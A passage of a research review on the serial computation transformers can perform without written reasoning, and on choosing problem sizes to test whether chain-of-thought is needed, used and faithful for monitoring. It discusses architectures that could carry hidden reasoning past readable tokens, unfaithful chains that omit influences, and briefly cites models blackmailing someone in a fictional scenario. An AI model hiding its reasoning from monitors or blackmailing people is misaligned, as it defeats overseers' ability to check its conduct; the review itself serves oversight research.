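The scores don't fit a constant chance of success per step. If the model got each step right 54.2% of the time, it would solve 29% of two-step problems and 16% of three-step problems, but it solved 53.8% of the two groups combined. One explanation is that calculator steps vary in size, since a single entry in a worked solution can contain several operations. The GSM8K paper describes its problems as needing two to eight steps, yet this count assigns only one step to 48 of them.

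Accuracy declines more gradually on MATH. Kurtulush used the number of equations as a rough measure of steps, and Qwen-2.5-32B's direct accuracy fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on problems with seven or more. With chain-of-thought, it fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. For programming problems, the breakdown by group implies an overall direct accuracy of about 16%, but the reported figure is 62.2%, so the breakdown can't be used to estimate a threshold.

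### How far to trust the word-problem threshold

Kurtulush labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", a term for the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. This label and the bound by Chen and colleagues that inspired the study both concern far larger problems, so they can't explain why a model fails at four steps.

Kurtulush checked the labels for the type of computation in each benchmark by having another language model classify 964 problems. Cohen's kappa was only 0.293, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement was on programming and science questions, and the two classifications agreed on 96% of GSM8K problems. The low agreement casts doubt on comparisons between benchmarks more than on the GSM8K table, because the step counts come from the worked solutions.

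The 32-token cap may also have inflated the direct scores, since it left room for a short calculation. To test for memorized answers, Kurtulush ran the models on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Qwen-2.5-32B's direct accuracy fell 9.5 points, from 39.9% to 30.4%, while its accuracy with chain-of-thought fell 3.6 points. The two smaller models' direct scores changed by less than 4 points.

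Kurtulush concludes that the architecture causes the failure on longer problems. The new numbers make it unlikely that memorization explains the large benefit of written steps, but they don't show whether the architecture limits the model or the model just never learned the right method. GPT-2 Small learned direct multiplication after only a change of training method, and the same could be true of word problems. Kurtulush also cites a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% on GSM8K with written steps but only 5.2% after fine-tuning on final answers. That fine-tuning gave the model no intermediate targets, so the experiment doesn't settle the question either.

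### Why the number of steps is a poor measure of size

The baker's problem has four written steps, but a network can calculate 12 × 3 and 8 × 1 at the same time. It then needs one addition and one subtraction, which makes three serial steps. If it can add and subtract several numbers at once, two are enough. A problem with four calculations, each using the result of the one before, would also have four written steps but a serial depth of four.

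Factual questions can also require several facts that don't depend on each other. To decide whether Marie Curie was born before Albert Einstein, a model can look up both birth years in parallel and compare them. A model that has learned to connect *Imagine* directly with Yoko Ono can answer a two-hop question about them with one lookup. A model may also guess correctly from the last words of a question without using any of the earlier facts.

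Some questions are harder than their number of hops suggests. Detkov and colleagues also tested the models on random networks of 50 to 60 nodes, given as a list of connections, with about three per node. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given node. They could name a node exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time, although they had all followed two hops perfectly in the chains of facts. About eight nodes are two hops away from any given node, so a random guess would be right roughly 14% of the time.

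The difference probably arises because each node here has several neighbours, while each fact in a chain leads to one next entity. The model also has to exclude nodes that can be reached by two connections but are direct neighbours of the starting node. A two-hop threshold on this task therefore represents a different amount of work from a two-hop threshold on chains of facts.

### How far ahead a model calculates

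In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models work out the whole solution before writing it. If they do, their internal values should contain the final answer early in the chain of thought. The researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answer from a model's internal values at each point in its written reasoning. They tested 12 kinds of problem on Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that they had trained to reason about these tasks.

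On parity problems, the models counted through the digits one by one. Until they had counted the last digit, the probes gave the correct answer a probability of about 50%, no better than guessing. Immediately afterwards, that probability rose to 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model. All the digits were in the prompt, so the models could in principle have calculated the answer earlier. But the probes found no sign of the result even just before the last digit, when the models had only one more digit to combine with the running count.

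Similarly, when the models had to decide whether two points in a graph lay on the same cycle, the answer became readable only after the written steps had followed a complete path or cycle. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 models scored close to chance on both the parity and cycle tasks, which suggests that they depended on the written steps.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few words of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues used these predictions to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its chain of thought. With a strict threshold on the probe's confidence, the model skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions but on none of the parity problems, and its average accuracy over all tasks barely changed. This is consistent with Kurtulush's finding that written steps helped only a little on knowledge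 questions.

These probes measure what a model calculates when it can write out its reasoning. This may be less than it can calculate when it must answer immediately, because it has little need to work out a digit in advance if it will do so in writing. On almost all the tasks, Qwen3-32B's direct answers were more accurate than the probes' best predictions from the start of its written reasoning. The point in a chain of thought at which probes can read the answer therefore can't be used to determine the input size at which direct answering fails.

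## How the threshold moves with depth, width, scale and training

The measured thresholds range from about two box swaps to more than 300 permutations. The table compares the main cases, and its last column indicates whether failure on larger inputs is more likely due to too few layers or to training that failed to produce a solution the network could express.

| Task | Complexity class | Model | Criterion | Threshold | Likelier cause |
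|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 products | complete for NC1 | 4 layers, purpose-trained | 90% | about 30 elements | Layers |
| A5 products | complete for NC1 | 24 layers, purpose-trained | 95% | about 310 elements | Layers |
| A4 × Z5 products | TC0 | 4 layers, purpose-trained | 50% | below 128 elements | Training, perhaps also layers |
| Swaps of four boxes | TC0 | Qwen3-14B | 50% | 2 to 4 swaps | Probably training |
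| Parity | TC0 | 2 layers, purpose-trained | near chance | by 100 bits | Training |
| Multiplication | TC0 | GPT-2 Small, trained on answers alone | 50% | below 4 digits | Training |
| Multiplication | TC0 | GPT-2 Small, steps removed gradually | 50% | above 9 digits | Unclear |
| Hops along a string | at least as hard as NC1 in general | 5 layers, purpose-trained | small error | 8 hops | Layers |
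| Paths in star graphs | reachability, complete for L in general | 8 layers, purpose-trained | better than guessing | 2 hops | Training |
| Facts recalled from memory | at least as hard as NC1 in general | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | 50% | from below 2 to between 2 and 4 hops | Unclear |
| Facts given in the prompt | at least as hard as NC1 in general | Kimi | 50% | 5 to 6 hops | Unclear |
| Grade-school word problems | mixed | Qwen-2.5-32B | 50% | 2 to 6 written steps | Unclear |

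"Layers" means that the threshold rose when researchers added layers and kept the training much the same. The shallower networks may still have had suitable weights, since extra layers may also make a solution easier to find.

It is easier to show that training caused a failure, because one success with the same architecture is enough. GPT-2 Small failed to multiply four-digit numbers with one training method but multiplied nine-digit numbers with another, using the same 12 layers. The evidence is weaker for parity and box swaps, because the explicit constructions that solve them with few enough layers assume more exact arithmetic or attention than a real model has.

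One result counts against the training explanation for swaps. *SanSi* (2026) trains Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on problems in which five people exchange objects in pairs and the model must name the final holder of one object. In training, that object changed hands up to eight times. After 2,000 training steps, the model's accuracy stayed at 75% or more only when the object changed hands three times or fewer. With four times as much training, the model still scored at chance on problems longer than those in training. Practice on the task was therefore not enough, although training with the correct answer after every swap might have helped more.

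The purpose-trained networks in the "layers" rows all had such targets at every position. Four-layer networks trained only on final A5 products failed even on lists of eight. So depth sets the threshold only when training succeeds, and on many tasks training fails.

### Is the growth with depth exponential?

In theory, the length a transformer can handle grows exponentially with its depth. To handle a list of A5 elements twice as long, it needs a fixed number of extra layers, four in the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal. It is less certain that trained networks improve exponentially.

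The networks of He and colleagues tracked about 8, 30 and 110 elements with two, four and eight layers. Each of the two increases is about 1.9 doublings, but the first took two extra layers and the second took four, so the layers needed per doubling rose from about one to about two. If the number of elements grew exponentially with depth, each doubling would need the same number of layers, and a curve through the first two points would reach about 420 elements at eight layers.

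A power law, in which doubling the depth always multiplies the length by the same factor, fits all three points:

t = 2.1 · L^1.9,

where L is the number of layers and t the tracked length. This gives about 7.8, 29 and 109.

Three points are too few to decide between the two curves, and the eight-layer point is the least reliable. The longest usable lists had 128 elements, so the test could not have measured a prefix of 420. A network that could track 420 elements should have tracked all 128, but the drop at about 110 may come from limited training.

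An exponential curve fits Merrill and Sabharwal's measurements at seven depths, from 6 to 24 layers, well. However, a power law with almost the same exponent, 1.9, typically differs from that curve by only about 20% over this range, while the measurements scatter around the curve by about 25%. Neither study therefore rules out that the length grows roughly with the square of the depth.

For larger models, the predicted list length depends heavily on the choice of curve. At 80 layers, the exponential curve predicts about a million elements, while the power law predicts two or three thousand.

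The best evidence for exponential growth with depth comes from a task of following hops along a string, where networks with two to six layers learned 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively. A power law through the first and last of these points would give about 2.8, 5.7 and 10 hops at three, four and five layers, more than the 2, 4 and 8 the networks learned. Sixteen was the most hops tested, so the six-layer network may be capable of more, which would make the power law fit even worse. However, the evidence covers only five depths, and the networks started with short chains when learning the task.

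### What large models do with extra layers

Extra layers raise the threshold only if the network uses them for further steps of computation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found little evidence that models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen families use them this way.

Csordás and colleagues skipped a single layer and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer had a large effect on later layers if it was in the first half of the network, but little effect if it was in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half still changed the next-token prediction. They conclude that the later layers work mostly independently of each other and adjust next-token probabilities instead of building on earlier results.

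They also tested whether longer problems shift the work to later layers, using 20 questions per hop count in MQuAKE and per difficulty level in MATH. The average position of the influential layers didn't change. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can guess many MQuAKE answers without following the hops. The measure also covers effects on later tokens, so it could miss steps that a model carries out at the position where it gives a one-token answer.

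Csordás and colleagues fitted linear formulas that predict the internal values of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of one network and the middle of the other. The larger model therefore seems to spread much the same computation over more layers. If it used its additional layers for new steps, the smaller model's values should predict the values in those layers poorly.

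Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to four sizes of Qwen 2.5. One of their measures of effective depth is the layer at which updates switch, on average, from erasing existing features to strengthening them. On grade-school word problems it gives these values for the instruction-tuned models:

| Model size | Layers | Effective depth |
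|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 |
| 7B | 28 | 20 |
| 14B | 48 | 32 |
| 32B | 64 | 46 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the share of layers that are effective stays about the same across model sizes. But the number of effective layers more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, so these figures alone don't rule out additional steps in larger models. Effective depth was no greater on competition mathematics than on common-sense questions, nor was it greater in models trained to write long chains of thought. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the effective depth by another measure is layer 1 on the word problems and layers 20 and 24 on the other two sets.

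Prediction errors on ordinary text lead to a similar conclusion. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, split a model's average error, or loss, into separate parts for width m, number of layers ℓ and amount of training data D:

loss = c_m / m^a + c_ℓ / ℓ^b + c_D / D^c + a constant.

The fit used about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling. It gave an exponent b of 1.2 ± 0.3, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. In another family of models, most middle layers rotated a token's internal vector by a small angle that was smaller in deeper models.

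Liu and colleagues think that many layers make similar, noisy estimates, and that averaging these partly cancels their errors. This makes a prediction more precise but adds no serial step. But their result describes most layers on most tokens. Few tokens in ordinary text require a long calculation, so a model could use its depth for serial steps on those without much effect on the average across tokens.

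Training on a suitable task can change how a network uses its layers. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics problems, and all of them used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning a Llama model didn't have this effect on most examples. The architecture therefore allows layers to build on each other's results, but models probably don't learn to do this in ordinary pretraining. This would explain why depth matters a lot for small networks trained on A5 but little for large models tracking a few box swaps.

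### Filler tokens and width

Filler tokens are tokens with no useful content, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. They give the network more positions to calculate with, but no more layers. With 100 dots, a four-layer network has 100 extra positions that work in parallel, but any calculation that starts in layer 1 still has to end by layer 4.

Written steps add depth because each token carries a result into the next forward pass. A filler dot carries no result, because it is the same whatever the network has calculated.

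More positions help when a task splits into many independent parts. For example, to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, a model can check different combinations at each filler dot's position, then determine at the final position whether any check succeeded. In an A5 product, by contrast, some multiplications need the results of others, and more positions don't reduce the number of sequential steps below what multiplying in pairs already achieves.

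Merrill and Sabharwal prove a general version of this limit. At fixed depth, a transformer stays within TC0 even if its width or the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the input length, provided its weights are easy enough to compute. Filler can still be useful in practice because TC0 contains some problems that look hard. In experiments by Pfau and colleagues (2024), cited by He and colleagues, filler reproduced some of the gains from written reasoning. Two-layer networks also computed parity on much longer strings when they had a blank token for every bit.

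These networks were trained with filler, and there is no reason to expect a model trained without it to use the extra positions well. When He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Qwen3 models on A5 problems with filler of the same length, no model scored above 3%. The same was true with no reasoning at all.

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares filler tokens with added depth. It trains an ordinary model, one that writes its steps, one with blank filler tokens, and two that add depth by feeding internal values back into the network. The two feedback models did best on problems deeper than those in training, even though their training included no intermediate steps.

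Greater width also lets each layer do more work in parallel. For small inputs, width can replace depth. For example, one wide layer can compute the parity of a fixed number of bits. On A5 it was a poor substitute, since each doubling of the width added only about seven elements to the input the model could handle.

### Comparing sizes within a family

Larger models in a family usually have more layers, more width and sometimes more training data, so a larger model's higher threshold could be due to any of these. Comparing models of equal depth is more informative.

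The 0.6B and 1.7B versions of Qwen3 both have 28 layers, but their direct accuracy on two box swaps was 8.7% and 23.3%, so additional layers can't explain the difference. The 4B and 8B versions both have 36 layers and scored almost the same, 46.3% and 44.7%. Accuracy doubled between 1.7B and 4B, but the 4B version is wider as well as eight layers deeper. With four or more swaps, all the models were at chance, including the 14B version, which has 40 layers.

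The 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5 also have the same depth, 28 layers. Without chain-of-thought, the 7B model solves 23.1% of grade-school word problems, and the 32B model, which has 64 layers, solves 39.9%. Testing the 1.5B model on the same problems would show how much accuracy improves with size when depth stays the same.

He and colleagues also tested competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. They let four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write out their reasoning, replaced it with filler, and then forced an answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%, and the largest model scored highest. He and colleagues take this to mean that larger models solve more problems in one pass. That is probably right, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, is from a different family than the other three, so its training may account for part of the gain.

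The effect of depth is even harder to determine in closed models. On multiplication, the fitted 50% threshold rose from 3.6 digits per factor for GPT-4o to 4.1 for GPT-5.4, but without these models' layer counts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether depth contributed. The company's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but even that difference could matter a lot. Doubling depth from 24 to 48 layers would raise the A5 threshold from about 310 elements to about 1,200 under the power law, or to about 10,000 under the exponential line.

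### Opaque serial depth as an upper limit

The number of layers is an imprecise measure of depth, because designers can divide the same operations into layers in different ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure called opaque serial depth, which doesn't depend on this division. It is the length of the longest calculation a model can do between two points that a person can read, such as the tokens of its chain of thought.

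They define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function using elementary operations on one or two numbers and has size at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

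- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies four values by weights, adds the results in pairs and applies the activation function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The bound is therefore 9. The same procedure gives the bounds for Gemma 3 in the table, at each model's maximum input length. The last two columns show how accurately the models tracked four boxes without written steps, a task on which guessing scores 4.2%.

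| Model | Upper bound on depth | Two swaps | 4 to 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 20.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 43.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | – | – |

Gemma 3 12B can take up to 8,754 steps in a pass by this count, yet it fails at four swaps. The bound limits what the model could compute with any setting of its weights, so it doesn't show what the model has learned in training. The bound also depends on the circuit used to calculate it. An automatic calculator by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives bounds about 28% higher for the same models, mainly because it misses ways to merge operations.

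The calculator gives a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many small subnetworks. The automatic bound for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters, is 11,268. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that mixtures of experts are probably shallower than ordinary models. The comparison is rough because the mixture had only 28 layers and an input of 512 tokens.

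Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a variant called NLS depth. Its gates can compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and the circuit may have at most 10^26 of them. Unlike a polynomial bound, this limit has a definite meaning for a single network. For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

layers · (4·⌈log2 width⌉ + ⌈log2 input length⌉ + 17).

For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, given 131,072 input tokens, this comes to 32 · (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Redwood Research finds no open model with written reasoning above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model were above 34,000.

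The variant also defines readable tokens more precisely. They must be text, or similar material such as code, that the model first learned to produce by imitating human-made data. They still count even if later training makes the reasoning hard to follow, so a company can calculate NLS depth before it trains a model.

NLS depth can't predict a threshold either. A single gate in these units can multiply two A5 elements, so a list of a million elements has a serial depth of only 20, far below 2,624. A model can also learn to do its written steps internally, as GPT-2 Small did with multiplication. Such training can raise the threshold considerably, but it doesn't change NLS depth. Redwood Research itself considers the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in the definition, because it comes from long sequences of very small calculations.

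Both measures are more useful for comparing architectures, because they show whether a design change lets a model take many more steps before it has to write something readable.

### Looped layers

A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before it writes a token, which adds serial depth without adding parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that about log2 n repetitions are enough for a fixed block to recognise any regular language or decide whether two vertices in a graph are connected. The connectivity construction also needs filler tokens.

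Writing only about log n tokens doesn't give a model the same power as looping. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains of that length is only polynomial in n, so a constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel. A loop passes on all of the network's internal values, which have too many possible combinations to check this way.

Trained models do benefit from loops. *SanSi* tests a looped model with about a third as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B. On a task called liar chains, its accuracy stayed at 75% or better for up to 3 steps with one loop, 6 with two and 11 with four, although the longest chains in training had 8 steps. On a second task, exchanged objects, it reached 2 steps with one loop and 9 with eight. Qwen3.5-4B, which makes a single pass, reached 3 steps on both tasks.

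Each loop added a few steps, and the threshold grew at most in proportion to the number of loops. This is much slower than exponential growth, but the short training problems may have limited the growth because they didn't require the model to combine steps more efficiently.

Another design feeds the network's final internal values back in as the next input, in place of a written token. The available depth is then the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of these hidden steps, so 1,000 steps would give a model 1,000 times the NLS depth of a single pass.

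Models don't always use this depth. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines CODI, a model with hidden steps. On three-step calculations, CODI formed both intermediate results in its hidden steps. On longer calculations, it did not form such a sequence, and the last input reached the answer without passing through the hidden steps. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, however, found that one of its models passed intermediate results from one hidden step to the next. Hidden steps therefore make longer calculations possible, but not every training method produces those calculations.

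Redwood Research points out that a network doesn't always gain a serial step with each token, even if it updates a stored state after every one. The updates of Gated DeltaNet, for example, can also run in parallel, and their serial depth then grows much more slowly than the input length.

### Sharing cached states between loops

A transformer stores some internal values for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only the values stored for that layer, so information can move to later tokens and higher layers but never to a lower layer.

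A looped model uses a lot of memory because every loop produces its own values. Geiping and colleagues (2025) describe saving memory by letting later loops overwrite the values of earlier ones. If a model runs four loops but has room for only two sets of values, loop 3 overwrites the values from loop 1. When the model runs loop 1 for the next token, it then reads the values it stored in loop 3 for the previous token.

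This creates a path from a late loop back to an early one. Each additional token can extend the calculation by two loops, so 500 tokens could support a chain of about 1,000 loops, even though each token gets at most four. Even filler tokens such as dots would add serial depth as well as width in such a model.

The design implies that this path exists, and Geiping and colleagues note that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. It is conjecture that a model trained this way would learn to use the path for long calculations, or that any leading commercial model has such a path.

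Redwood Research notes that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. It considers greater depth a possible reason but says the cause is unclear. The chief scientist's statement about depth makes a large increase per pass unlikely. If his figure covers only a single pass, stored values might still carry a longer calculation from token to token.

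## Choosing problem sizes for tests of written reasoning

Someone who supervises a model by reading its chain of thought needs to know whether its answers depend on the written steps. Researchers test this by altering or removing the steps and checking whether the answer changes, but the result depends heavily on problem size. If a problem is small enough for the model to answer directly, an unchanged answer shows only that the model could manage without the steps. If problems are so large that the model fails even with the steps, changing them can't lower accuracy much. A useful test needs problems of intermediate size that the model can solve only with written reasoning.

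### Two curves and the range between them

To find this range, a tester plots accuracy against size twice, once for direct answers and once with chain-of-thought. The range starts where direct accuracy has fallen almost to the guessing baseline and ends where accuracy with chain-of-thought is no longer high. The 50% threshold is too low a starting point because the model still solves many problems of that size without written reasoning.

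In this example with invented numbers, a model tracks a ball under one of five cups through a series of swaps, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. The tester uses 200 problems per size.

| Swaps | Direct answers | Solved directly, corrected for guessing | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 72% | 65% | 99% |
| 8 | 36% | 20% | 98% |
| 16 | 24% | 5% | 96% |
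| 32 | 20% | 0% | 88% |
| 64 | 20% | 0% | 61% |

If a tester wants the model to solve at most 5% of the problems directly and at least 95% with written steps, only problems with 16 swaps qualify. At four swaps, the model can solve about two thirds of the problems without written steps, so most answers could stay correct when the steps are damaged, even if the model normally relies on them. At 64 swaps, it gets 39% wrong even with its steps intact.

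With 200 problems, a direct score of 24% could come from a true accuracy of about 30%, in which case the model would be solving 13% of the problems directly. A careful tester would therefore also try 20 and 24 swaps. They would then run the actual test on fresh problems, because the direct score at the chosen size may have been low partly by luck.

The range of suitable problem sizes can be narrow or even empty. On A5 products, Qwen3-32B's direct answers were already at chance on lists of four, but even with its full chain of thought the model got only 62% of those lists right.

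He and colleagues also asked Qwen3 models to count marked items in a text whose length grows with n. They compared the models' accuracy with the full chain of thought to their accuracy with filler in its place.

| n | Qwen3-14B, full chain | Qwen3-14B, filler | Qwen3-32B, full chain | Qwen3-32B, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 56% | 99% | 97% |
| 6 | 99% | 46% | 99% | 65% |
| 8 | 96% | 45% | 97% | 38% |
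| 16 | 97% | 20% | 97% | 17% |

Without its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B's accuracy is 2 percentage points lower at n = 4 and 80 points lower at n = 16. A tester who used only the shortest texts would have concluded that the model didn't need its written steps.

### Erasing, cutting and shuffling the steps

The MATH-500 experiment with filler is one of several such tests by He and colleagues. In it, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%, for Qwen3-32B and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They also tested Qwen3-32B on two years of AIME, a harder American competition.

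The chain of thought was erased by replacing it with filler, random tokens or repetitions of the question, or by leaving it empty. With filler, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on AIME24 and 69 on AIME25. The results of the four methods were within 11 points of each other.

The models can solve some MATH-500 problems whether or not they use a chain of thought, as with the short lists in the invented example. AIME is the better test for Qwen3-32B, which solves almost no AIME problems without a chain of thought.

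When its chain of thought was cut off after the first 25%, 50% and 75%, Qwen3-32B scored 13%, 33% and 60% on AIME24. The correct answer already appeared in the part that was kept for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. The model therefore seems mostly to have copied an answer it had already written, and rarely to have finished the remaining work in one pass.

Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark. The shuffle came after the model had finished reasoning, so this result doesn't mean that the order of the reasoning was unimportant. One intact sentence usually states the answer, and the model can find it anywhere in the chain. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

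| Change to the finished chain | What it means if accuracy survives | What it means if accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Erase it | The model can solve these problems without the chain's content | It needed the content, or the replacement disturbed it |
| Keep only the beginning | The beginning contains the answer, or enough to finish in one pass | The model could not finish from there in one pass |
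| Shuffle the sentences | The model can find the answer in any order | The model needs the order, or the disorder confused it |
| Shuffle the tokens | The loose tokens are enough to recover the answer | The model cannot recover the answer from them, or the disorder confused it |

A serious objection to these tests is that a drop after shuffling can come entirely from how a model reads its chain. He et al. prove that two transformers can write identical, correct chains and still react in opposite ways to a shuffle. One outputs the most frequent item in its chain, regardless of order. The other first checks that the chain is in the proper order and gives a fixed answer if it isn't. In a hand-coded version, the first stayed at 100% after a token shuffle, while the second fell to below 2%.

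Their results contain a likely case. One version of Qwen3-8B, further trained on mathematics, scored 27% on MATH-500 with an empty chain but only 8% with a token-shuffled one. A shuffled chain can't contain less information than an empty one, so the shuffled text itself must have lowered the score.

He and colleagues consider erasing the chain more conclusive, because their theorem shows that any model without its chain can only guess on long enough A5 lists. No such limit is known for competition mathematics, and erasure can also mislead. On parity, their small networks that had learned to write out the steps fell to about 50% when the chain was erased. Yet 15 of 18 networks that had learned to answer directly, with the running parity as a target at every position, scored at least 99.7%. So the drop came from how the chain-trained networks had learned the task, which can be done without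 a chain.

Filler can also change accuracy. On four-digit multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues found that counting from 1 to 100 before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8%. Lists of animals or colours lowered Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, largely because it abandoned the answer format. Testers can partly guard against such effects by erasing the chain in several ways and comparing the results with ordinary direct answers.

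Artificial changes to a chain of thought can also make it look less important than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted doubts and ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences written by hand or by other models had little effect on the decision. The researchers also regenerated the model's own reasoning many times from the same point. When the model itself produced sentences with the same meaning, they had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. A model may ignore text it would not have written. The experiment tested decisions rather than calculations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to mathematics.

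### Needed, used and truthful

A chain of thought is needed if the model fails without it. It is used if the model's answer depends on the content of the steps. It is truthful if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer, including what influenced it. An input size above which the model fails without a chain of thought is evidence only that the chain is needed.

A correct answer after written steps doesn't show that the model used those steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on worked solutions to unrelated problems still answered 82% of familiar types of problem correctly, although they never wrote a valid solution. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues could read a model's final answer from its internal values well before it was clear from the text, especially on easy questions that mainly tested recall. They found more signs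 of genuine reasoning on difficult science questions with several steps.

Changing one step to something false but plausible is a better test of whether a model uses its written reasoning than shuffling the chain, because the chain stays readable and the edit is less likely to confuse the model. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* applies this test to a box-swapping task, replacing one written arrangement with a different valid one and letting the model continue. Qwen3-14B carried on from the false arrangement and gave the matching wrong answer 99.6% of the time. Without written steps, it failed at four or more swaps, so on this task it both needed and used its chain.

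Qwen3-0.6B followed the edit only 18% of the time because it often couldn't carry out the swaps in writing, not because it was reasoning silently. On problems where its own steps had been correct up to the edit, it followed the edit 44% of the time. The size range therefore needs an upper limit, because the test can't measure whether a model uses its written steps if the model can't do the task in writing.

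*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) applies a similar edit and finds that the chain's influence depends on the task's difficulty. The paper notes that the edit is artificial, but that models in use also encounter wrong steps they didn't write, such as a faulty result from a software tool.

### How faithfulness studies set difficulty

A few recent studies of whether chains of thought are truthful first checked that the model failed without one. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gave models mathematics questions they couldn't solve, with clues to the answers. Some clues were simple and others were puzzles. The study counted a clue as requiring chain-of-thought if the model gave the clue's answer a probability of at most 1% without reasoning. It kept only clues that the model solved at least 95% of the time with reasoning.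 These limits correspond to the two ends of the usable range of problem sizes, but they apply to individual clues.

In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps of deciphering the clue nor mentioned using it. The models were not reliably faithful under a stricter standard that required them to acknowledge the clue, even when the clue was complex. They almost always wrote out the steps but didn't always say where the steps came from. METR also had to prompt the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

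Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, set a similar limit but reached a less reassuring result. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted the chain as necessary for a patient if the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% without it. They then removed one fact from the patient's record and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis with a chain. From the two success rates they calculated

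R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with.

If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 20%, so the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a record entry called "query on thyroxine". Almost no chains included either as a reason.

The two studies are compatible because the chain of thought played a different role in each. Deciphering METR's puzzles takes several steps that have to appear somewhere, while a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without any step devoted to it. To check whether this influence bypassed the written reasoning, Bürger and colleagues added the fact only after the model had settled on an answer. The effect was then 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence passed through the written reasoning, though it was never mentioned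 there. Macar and colleagues found something similar with hints in multiple-choice questions, where the bias built up gradually over many sentences.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't record everything that happens in a network. That is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help a supervisor who needs to know about the missing influence.

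To make a test of truthfulness informative, researchers have to calibrate the difficulty of the reasoning they hope to see in the chain. The difficulty of the surrounding question is a poor substitute, because a hard question can come with an easy hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that models were less likely to be faithful about hints on harder questions, and *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also reports more unfaithful chains on harder tasks. These results seem to show that harder problems make chains less truthful, but METR found that the three types of hint it copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model it tested, so the models could use them without writing anything.

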